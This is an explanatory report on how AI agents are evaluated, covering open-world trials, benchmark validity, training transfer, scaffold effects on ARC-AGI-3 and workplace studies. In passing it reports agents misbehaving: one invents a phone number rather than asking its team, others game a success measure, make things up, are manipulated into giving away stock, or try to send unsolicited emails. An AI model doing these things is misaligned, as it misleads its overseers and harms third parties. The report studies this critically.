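Kapoor and colleagues set up a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such trials regularly. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The team chose a simple app because they were more interested in the paperwork of publishing than in the programming. A developer has to obtain signing certificates, publish a privacy policy, prepare screenshots, fill in compliance forms and respond to Apple's reviewers.

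The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that can run for days. It had its own virtual Mac, email account and developer accounts. The trial would count as a success if the app appeared in the store, and the team also counted how often the agent needed help. The team told the agent that this was an evaluation and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, but that requests to solve a CAPTCHA, for example, would not. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees, and the team did two dry runs without submitting anything to Apple.

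In the real run, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The whole run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had replied, which it did every five minutes because the team had shortened OpenClaw's usual interval of half an hour. Partway through, without being told to, the agent started delegating the checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At $35 an hour, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400.

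People intervened five times. Four of the interventions were due to Apple's security rules, the team's own requirement to approve the release, and a crash in OpenClaw. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent asked for help when it couldn't find login details that the team had already given it. After a team member suggested reusing them, the agent found a stored access key and carried on without logging in.

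The logs, unlike the outcome, also showed that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction, instead of asking the team. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the warning about unnecessary requests may have encouraged this. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and its store screenshot has obvious formatting errors, so approval is only a rough check of quality. Because Apple's reviewers raised no objections, the trial didn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection, which is often the slow part of the process for a human developer.

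The trial is good evidence that an agent can take a bounded task through an outside organisation's bureaucracy and keep working on it for days. It is weaker evidence about work with an unclear goal, because the agent always knew what counted as success.

### Three tasks from a researcher's own job

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand three of his organisation's tasks to agents, as he describes in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026). He chose tasks that matter in his work but that he expected to be fairly hard for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, about as much effort as he would make in practice. An agent passed only if he would use the result.

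In the first task, Claude Code had to rebuild the website for an economic model with more than 40 adjustable parameters. It could use the original website and the paper describing the model. It quickly produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions were far from the real model's, and some features were missing.

The second task was an article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 the topic, the survey questions and the results. Claude's first draft had no graphs, omitted some of the questions and gave explanations without evidence. Ho then made about forty comments over two rounds, as his colleagues would on a draft of his. The article improved, but it still had so many small errors that he thought starting again would be easier. This is useful evidence about the objection that one-shot tests are unfair to AI, because the feedback Claude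 received wasn't enough.

The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to the newsletter service Substack. It is the easiest task for a person, though it takes Ho about two tedious hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, couldn't reliably copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

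The agent in Kapoor and colleagues' app trial also had to operate a browser and click through dialogs, but it succeeded. It had a newer model, two dry runs and eight hours of preparation, and it could do much of the work by typing commands. Similar preparation might have prevented some of the failures in Ho's tests, but his results are probably closer to what a busy employee would have got at the time.

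Ho gave even odds that AI would complete the website task on its first try by late 2027, the publishing task by mid-2028, and the article, after two rounds of comments, by late 2028 or early 2029. These are one person's estimates. Hong later tried newer models on Epoch's work and also found that none met the organisation's standard, which suggests that Ho's results weren't just due to his choice of tools.

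Even if all three forecasts come true, Ho doesn't expect to lose his job at that point, because the tasks are only part of his work. His example is Epoch AI's podcast. If a model wrote better questions than the staff, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording, which nobody can prepare in advance. A list of tasks drawn up today would probably leave out asking follow-up questions, since people tend to notice such bottlenecks only when they reach them.

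### Running a shop

Work on an app or an article ends when someone accepts it, but running a shop is ongoing. In June 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small automated shop in Anthropic's office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock, set prices and dealt with customers for several weeks. It lost a substantial amount of money because it planned badly, made things up and gave excessive discounts.

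The second phase used newer models in several locations. Anthropic reported a profit every week, and the agent no longer made many of the earlier mistakes. But when *Wall Street Journal* journalists tried to manipulate it, they persuaded it to give away its stock. Average results from ordinary weeks with friendly customers would not have revealed this weakness.

In the third phase, Andon Labs gave another agent, Luna, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. Luna is supposed to choose the products, design the brand, hire human employees and make a profit. This goes well beyond execution work because the agent has to decide what kind of business could be profitable.

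The shops test how well an agent handles the consequences of its earlier decisions, which the other trials hardly test. If it buys too much of something in March, it still has the stock in April. But the phases don't measure progress in the models very well, because the locations and setup also changed. Kapoor and colleagues also list the cost of running the agent as undisclosed. If it cost more than the shop earned, the weekly profit would be evidence of a successful demonstration more than of a viable business. In the first two phases, the company reporting the results also made the model.

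### Research questions with no published answer

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a later CRUX trial with even more open-ended work. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked them to write their own papers on those questions. The original authors then graded the results on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

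One question was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" down into separate traits and adjust them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for analysing tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. Neither question included hints about promising approaches.

Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, with $3,000 for model use plus credits for renting processors. It could delegate work to subagents and have several AI tools review its drafts. People intervened three times, to repair a fault in the scaffold, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable draft.

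The authors rejected both papers, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the alarm paper 1 ("Strong Reject"). Yet the agents had done all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the trial, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Both authors also found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own first attempts.

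The agents were weakest at deciding what to do when an idea didn't work. They tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them quickly and settled for something less interesting. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The alarm agent tried and abandoned six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". A reviewing subagent had made the same criticism, but the alarm agent had responded to most reviews by adding qualifications instead of trying something new.

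Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget, though it could check the remaining amount at any time. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

To test whether the scaffold had caused the poor result, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex instead of OpenClaw. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget and spent the full $3,000 in just over two days. It found a more realistic dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. The similar result makes the scaffold a less likely cause, although the team spent less time adapting Codex than OpenClaw.

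The results also call for caution because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents had only six days, much less than the graders had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the agents left money unspent and the graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed the alarm agent towards its negative result. The team couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in AI research.

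This trial bears most directly on the argument that work is the sum of its tasks. The agents completed nearly all the tasks a benchmark author could have specified in advance, such as running an experiment or fixing an environment, and the papers still failed. This was execution work by a broad definition, because the researchers had set the question. The case is extreme, though, because a conference paper has to contain something new, while a sales director would be satisfied with a correct and readable memo. The trial is therefore better evidence about work in which the worker has to judge which results are worth having than about office work in general.

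### One compiler, two opinions

People can disagree about an open-world evaluation even when they accept all the facts. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost about $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and passed 99% of a demanding set of tests. But the programs it produced ran more slowly than those from GCC, a standard compiler, even with GCC's speed optimizations turned off. One user complained that it couldn't compile "hello world", the short program beginners write first, without extra setup.

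At about the same time, Wilson Lin of the software company Cursor had hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents build a web browser in a week. They wrote more than a million lines of code. The browser could display simple websites, but it was far from ready for ordinary users, and some people couldn't compile it.

Enthusiasts said the agents had done months of expert work in days, while critics said no one would want to use the resulting software. Kapoor and colleagues think it was unclear what either project was measuring. Both were impressive as tests of whether agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but much less so as tests of whether agents can produce software that people can rely on. If the developers had said beforehand that they were testing sustained work on a well-defined task, complaints about the compiler's speed would have been mostly irrelevant.

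### What a single run can show

An open-world evaluation can reveal abilities that a benchmark would miss, because people can clear obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a crashed program or a login that only a human may approve. Evaluators can also spend far more on each task than would be practical in a benchmark, where 500 tasks at $1,000 a run would cost $500,000 per model.

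The drawback is that one run gives very little information about how often an agent would succeed. A standard way to express this is the exact 95% interval, which leaves out any success rate so low that a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability below 2.5%. (It leaves out very high rates by the same rule.) With one trial, the probability of one success is simply the success rate p, so the lower limit is 2.5%. For n successes in n trials, the lower limit is

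p = 0.025^(1/n)

| Result | Success rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 trial | 2.5% to 100% |
| 0 successes in 1 trial | 0% to 97.5% |
| 0 successes in 2 trials | 0% to 84% |
| 6 successes in 6 trials | 54% to 100% |
| 36 successes in 36 trials | 90% to 100% |

The published app is therefore consistent with an agent that fails 39 times out of 40. To show a success rate of at least 90%, the agent would have to publish 36 apps in a row, which would cost about $36,000. The two rejected research papers, counted only as two failures, are consistent with a success rate of up to 84%.

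This calculation uses only the outcomes, but the evaluators also have the logs. There they can see that the app agent got through dozens of steps competently, which makes a lucky success less likely. They can also see where it might have failed, for example if an Apple reviewer had tried to call the invented number. The research papers were far from being accepted, and three runs failed in similar ways, so a success rate of 84% is hard to believe, although the interval alone doesn't rule it out.

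How much the uncertainty matters depends on what someone wants to know. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing their results because agents might soon flood the App Store with spam. Even a low success rate is worrying when the concern is spam. If each submission cost $25 and only 2.5% succeeded, a spammer would pay about $1,000 per published app, plus the cost of checking for Apple's replies. But an agent with a 2.5% success rate would be useless to a firm that wanted it to handle app releases.

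Single runs are also a poor way to rank agents. Suppose one agent succeeds 70% of the time and another 50%. If each gets one attempt, the better agent comes out ahead 35% of the time, the worse one comes out ahead 15% of the time, and they tie the other half of the time. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend open-world evaluations for finding out what agents can do, not for comparing them.

### Making the trials more trustworthy

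Selective reporting is probably the most serious risk, because a company can try something many times and publish only the success. An agent with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Kirgis and colleagues make the same complaint about AI systems whose papers have passed anonymous peer review, since the developers don't have to say how many other papers reviewers rejected. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting the success rate for a given budget, or over many attempts, alongside the best result. This rate is only meaningful if evaluators also disclose their failures. Failures would be harder to hide if evaluators announced each trial before it started, which a project that runs trials regularly could easily do.

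Human help can also make an agent look more capable than it is. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and his collaborators asked Claude Code and Codex to train a model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and gamed the measure of success when working alone, but Claude Code succeeded with human guidance. A report that left out the guidance would have made it look as if Claude Code could do the task alone. Evaluators can avoid this by recording every intervention and the reason for it, so that readers can judge whether the help was incidental.

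Some of the help an agent gets comes before the trial starts. An engineer at Cloudflare, an internet services company, used Claude to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, for about $1,100. Later commenters pointed out that the agent had relied heavily on tests and software that people had already written. A list of interventions during the trial wouldn't include this help, so evaluators also need to describe what the agent started with.

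Real settings change too. Apple can revise its forms, and the internet accumulates solutions that an agent can copy, so the same trial may be easier a year later even if the models haven't improved. Unpublished research questions partly solve this, but each works only until the paper appears. The persona paper has since been published, so the next trial will need a new question, which may be easier or harder. Published logs also help, because outsiders can check what the agent looked up.

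Evaluators who read logs rely heavily on their own judgement. The record of a long run can be far too large for anyone to read in full, and people tend to notice what they expect. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. To counter this bias, they collected predictions from twelve collaborators before the trial and reported where the team disagreed about the causes of failure. Some blame a lack of creativity, for instance, while others think the agents became fixed on an early conclusion. The team also released the reviews and much of the underlying record, and invited researchers who disagree to work with them on later trials.

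Trials in real settings can also affect people who never agreed to take part. In a project called AI Village, for example, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend having a second agent watch the first and flag problems as they happen.

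## What task scores say about general capability

An open-world trial can show that an agent managed one piece of work, and a benchmark can show how often it succeeds across many smaller ones. People usually want to conclude something broader. If an agent passes 90 of 100 sales-analysis tasks, each with its own spreadsheets and answer key, one could draw three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that it would pass most other tasks of this kind, that it could do a business analyst's job, or that it is generally capable.

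### Three conclusions from one score

To support the conclusion about other sales tasks, evaluators need new tasks written by the same rules, a check that the agent didn't see them in training, and a grader that marks correctly. It also helps to vary details that shouldn't matter, and to look at scores on individual questions as well as the average. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the average score changed by less than 1 percentage point, but scores on individual questions moved by nearly 7 points on average, some up and some down.

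Supporting the conclusion about the job requires tasks that represent what analysts do, including the parts that benchmarks tend to omit. It also requires evidence that systems with higher scores do the job better, which means testing several systems on both the benchmark and the job. A successful local trial doesn't provide that evidence, as Reynolds shows with an invented law firm that tries an AI research assistant on its own files. After lawyers have reviewed the drafts, 1 of 200 memos on termination clauses still has a defect, which is within the firm's tolerance, but 18 of 200 memos on reasonable notice do, which is not. The firm learns what it needs to know about this assistant from the trial, but the trial would have been just as informative without the developer's benchmark.

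Reynolds's general point is that evidence for two separate steps may not support taking them one after the other:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are inferences, Warr means that the evidence justifies an inference, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making C₁ and then C₂. The two inferences connect only if they concern the same system, kind of case, conditions, outcome and period. For example, one study might test a model on legal questions with the relevant text supplied, and another might test memos that lawyers have corrected. Both studies concern legal work, but the result of one isn't the starting point of the other. Reynolds also gives a real example of inferences that don't connect. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

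Claims about general capability are the hardest to support with task scores. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested construct validity by comparing how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks, eight of which they had to drop. Models' rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched their rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as their rankings on other reasoning benchmarks, so high scores on both types are weak evidence of two separate abilities. Whether an AI model marked the answers was also a better predictor of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models than whether the benchmarks claimed to measure the same thing.

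One explanation is that a single general ability lies behind most of the scores. Reynolds cites a study of 591 models on 12 tests that found a strong common factor, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate out such a factor. But correlations show whether models rank similarly across tests, not how good they are. Models could rank in the same order at coding and at calming angry clients even if all of them were terrible with clients. The 591-model study also used only single-turn tasks, so it is poor evidence about agents.

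Adding subjects to a benchmark isn't enough to show that a model has general ability. A model that passes tests in law, mathematics and coding may have that ability, or it may just be good at short tasks with complete inputs and a familiar format. The scores fit both explanations equally well, and so would a pass in a fourth subject with the same format. To tell the explanations apart, an evaluator has to change the format, for example by removing files or letting the facts change during the work. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly argues from validity theory that more abstract conclusions need stronger evidence.

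### Training on whatever can be scored

High scores may also reflect training on the kind of task in the benchmark. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Like a benchmark, this method requires precise tasks and an automatic grader. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some evaluation platforms, such as Harbor, double as training platforms. Keeping the test tasks secret prevents a model from memorising them, but the model may still have trained on very similar public tasks.

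*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) measures how far such training carries over. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, web browsing and other office work. They trained it first to imitate another model's successful attempts, then on automatically graded attempts of its own. They tested it on 40 unseen tasks from the same collection and on five outside benchmarks.

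| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks from the same collection | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (tasks using many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

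The model gained an average of 5.4 points on the outside benchmarks, less than a third of its 17.5-point gain on the collection's own unseen tasks. The larger figure alone would therefore have overstated the improvement elsewhere. Still, the model improved on all five outside benchmarks, including on software repairs, which this training did not include. It seems to have picked up some useful habits. On SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, it tested its code in 73.3% of runs, up from 37.5%.

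The exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. The 17.5-point gain represents seven more tasks out of 40, and the study covers one training run without confidence intervals. Toolathlon, the outside benchmark with the largest gain, also shared some tools with the training tasks. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training collection. All five outside benchmarks have their own fixed scoring, so the study can't show whether the training helps with work that has no clear measure of success.

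In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on mathematics problems and used a program to check its answers. They trained another on open-ended conversation, where a separate model trained on human preferences scored its replies.

Mathematics training raised the share of problems a model solved on one coding test from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training included almost no programming. It also raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversation, from 4.3% to 29.9%. But a copy of the model trained on conversation did nearly as well at mathematics and reached 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2. Even a model trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers reached only 30.3%.

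This suggests that practice on checkable tasks helps with open-ended ones, but less than practice on open-ended tasks does. The evidence comes from small models and short exchanges, not from office work. An AI model also judged the conversations, so the conversation-trained copy may have partly learned to produce what AI judges rate highly. However, it still led on a second test after a correction for length and formatting.

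Transfer between two domains can also depend on which one a model is trained on. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on mathematics helped in every other domain tested, while training on those domains had neutral or negative effects elsewhere. An agent trained on thousands of sales memos with answer keys might therefore get better at checking totals of any kind but no better at noticing when to call finance.

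### One model, two scores

A score can also understate what an agent can do if the agent has a poor scaffold or a small budget, or gets stuck on a CAPTCHA. The time limits and missing software in the first Remote Labor Index tests probably had this effect.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 are an unusually clear example. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation that runs the test, reports results with two scaffolds. In the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

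| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold (rounded cost) | Provider Adapter (rounded cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is still at least 35.9 points when the settings match. Astra scored higher, at a lower cost, with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort without the adapter.

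Both figures measure a model and its scaffold together, which Xu and colleagues rightly treat as the agent. The 62.7% is better for comparing models, because ARC Prize runs them all in the Standard scaffold, where OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports instead compared the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes an improvement in the model with a change of scaffold. The 99.9% matters more to a firm that wants to use Astra, because any developer can use the same context-management features.

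The 99.9% score is also evidence about the model itself. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter preserves Astra's own reasoning and doesn't supply solutions, so the ability to solve the games must largely have been in the model already. The Standard scaffold hid part of this ability by discarding anything the model hadn't written down. The people who set the human baseline could remember their earlier moves, so the adapter allows a fairer comparison with them in this respect.

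Other scaffolds add more than memory. One called PRO-LONG let Astra run code, which it used to write its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% without a scaffold from Nvidia and cleared every level with it, so the Standard scores of other models may be understated as well.

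Both figures come from one kind of problem. When Astra launched, it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The model it replaced had the same score, even though Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was much higher. On a later version of the index with harder tasks, Astra scored 53 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47. How much more capable Astra looks in general therefore depends on which tests go into the average.

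### General intelligence as valuable work

Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are based on task performance. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, success on a wide range of professional tasks can count as direct evidence of general intelligence, even if no one has shown that one underlying ability explains that success.

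*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the best defence of such definitions, which is that they measure what society cares about, since AGI matters largely because of what it would do to work. But the paper also objects that they mix capability with the economics of deployment. If a definition requires AI to be cheaper than people, as some do, a system could stop being AGI because electricity became more expensive. The problem is worse for the $100 billion profit threshold reported in *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which attributes it to leaked documents from Microsoft and OpenAI, because profits also depend on prices and competitors.

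Other researchers don't think economic value has much to do with generality. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* calls the charter's definition "clearly not general" because it covers only the tasks that people pay for. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead measures AI against the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person, and explicitly doesn't try to predict automation.

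Even under the charter's definition, a high score on office tasks is only partial evidence of general capability. The definition covers "most economically valuable work", which includes physical work and digital work that benchmarks omit. It also requires a system to be highly autonomous, and an agent isn't if someone has to find the files it needs and correct its drafts.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) contrasts definitions based on the tasks a system can do with definitions based on the tasks it can learn. ARC Prize uses the second type, defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could satisfy one type of definition and fail the other, for example by doing every current office task well but being unable to learn a new one.

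### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that workers are valuable largely because they learn on the job. The sales analyst's fourth quarterly memo will probably be better than her first, because by then she knows why finance and sales disagree, whom to ask about missing orders, and that the director always wants customers split by size. An agent that starts afresh each quarter has to be told all this again. Most benchmarks can't measure this difference because they treat every task as independent.

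The usual reply is that software around the model can supply this kind of learning. An agent can keep notes, search a store of past work, or hold its whole history in a long context (the text a model can take into account at once). Astra's results with the Provider Adapter partly support this, because preserving earlier reasoning made such a difference within a game, but they don't show that an agent would improve from one job to the next.

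*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents learn from earlier problems. Its benchmark, CL-Bench, gives an agent a sequence of related problems in each of six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and disease outbreaks. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that has obscure table names and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars. An agent that learns these conventions needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

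To separate learning from existing skill, Asawa and colleagues also run the same agent without any memory of earlier problems. They then calculate

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, 25.4%, with its full history left in the context. Most of the dedicated memory systems did worse. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history but 7.8% with a notepad and 8.6% with ACE, a more elaborate system that cost over three times as much to run as the full history. Mem0, which retrieves stored memories, gained 20.2%, about the same as the full history, but its overall score was lower. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong.

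Results also varied greatly between fields. Claude Code gained 65.1% on sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database questions, but no system learned much from a series of epidemiological studies.

These results weaken the strongest form of Patel's objection, because the agents learned from experience without retraining. They don't show that agents learn as well as employees do. The sequences had only tens of problems, far fewer than a worker meets in a year. The 25.4% figure compares agents with a maximum score that people might not reach either, so it doesn't mean that agents learned a quarter of what a person would. The tested models, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the newest, and the study didn't include systems that update the model itself.

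*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* notes that it is unclear whether using information in the context counts as learning. An employer hardly cares whether the convention for returns is stored in the model or in a file, as long as the next memo is right. The difference matters more for judging general intelligence, because a file of past corrections might help with the next sales memo without helping the agent learn a new job.

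### Has general AI arrived?

According to TNW, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on Astra's 99.9% score. OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", which is a claim only about the benchmark. ARC Prize says "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and TNW quotes its co-founder Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

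The case is also incomplete under OpenAI's own definition. On AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 simulated business workflows, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 68.5% with partial credit, but Astra completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of them. That was the best result Artificial Analysis reported, but there is no human score to compare it with, so we can't tell from it whether Astra outperforms people.

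*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes a broader argument by Chen and colleagues in *Nature* that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence when judged by a series of increasingly demanding levels of performance. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* replies that such a series is only as good as the tests at each level.

Chen and colleagues could answer that we also judge people's intelligence by their performance. But when a person passes a difficult exam, we know from long experience what people who pass such exams can usually do. We have little such experience with AI models, and it quickly goes out of date. In a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks that Reynolds cites, a single factor explained 92% of the variation in scores among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived.

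## What AI systems do in actual jobs

Companies have now used AI agents in paid work long enough to have records of four things: which tasks workers hand to agents, how much help the agents need, how much more the workers produce, and whether the company benefits. In the quarterly sales analysis, the analyst might hand the regional totals to an agent, which might finish them without help or need to be told about the missing northern orders. She might use the time she saves to write three memos instead of two. The third memo might help the company sell more, or nobody might read it. A company can therefore hand over most of its tasks and see little change in its profits.

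### What people hand over

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development its models do. It estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, and automated judges can be too generous. The rise is probably too large to come only from a change in how the models rate, but the 26% figure is uncertain. The figure also measures who directs the work, not how often Claude finishes it alone.

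OpenAI reported on that question in the same month. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. Because this figure excludes failed tasks, the agents must have finished an even smaller share of all such tasks alone. If they succeeded on 70% of tasks, for example, they would have finished fewer than 35% unaided. The figure includes both trivial interventions, like approving a login, and those that supplied the idea that made the work succeed.

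Both companies measured their own staff, who know these models better than almost anyone. For ordinary users, OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analyses more than 800,000 messages from people using ChatGPT in the United States. Of the work-related messages, 16.8% concern tasks associated with an occupation other than the user's own. The share is 43.5% among messages about tasks specific to some occupation. In one example, a salesperson explores customer data that might once have gone to an analyst. The director in the sales analysis might likewise never send his message.

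OpenAI took the occupational boundaries from O\*NET and used ChatGPT to sort the messages, according to *Work at the Frontier*, the source of these figures. A message doesn't show whether the answer was good enough to use. The salesperson may look at ChatGPT's chart and then call the analyst anyway. People also did some of each other's work before AI, so the 16.8% doesn't measure how much AI has changed who does which work.

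### Trials with software developers

Randomised trials give better evidence about worker output, because researchers assign AI use at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) summarises several trials in which developers finished isolated coding tasks 21–56% faster with AI. In early 2025, METR ran a trial on real work instead and found that AI slowed down experienced developers maintaining their own open-source projects.

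METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. The developers listed the tasks they intended to do, METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one, and the developers recorded their time. The table combines the results of both trials, as reported in METR (2026).

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
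|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both confidence intervals in the second trial include zero effect. METR also considers the trial's data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

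A trial can miss a large effect if developers withhold a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but 2 with AI. AI cuts her total from 60 hours to 42, or by 30%. If she withholds the long task, the trial will show no effect.

METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also put off some developers. Those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when METR barred them from using AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was.

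METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence about how much. The missing tasks suggest that the true saving is larger than the table shows. But some developers said they now choose tasks that suit AI, so the hours they save may overstate the value they gain. For example, a task that takes 2 hours with AI instead of 20 without it may be one that nobody would otherwise have done.

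The first trial is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but it is still a useful warning that speed on isolated tasks may not carry over to a large project the developer already knows well.

### A company that set out to double its output

He et al. followed a mid-sized software company for much longer than any trial, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

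| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
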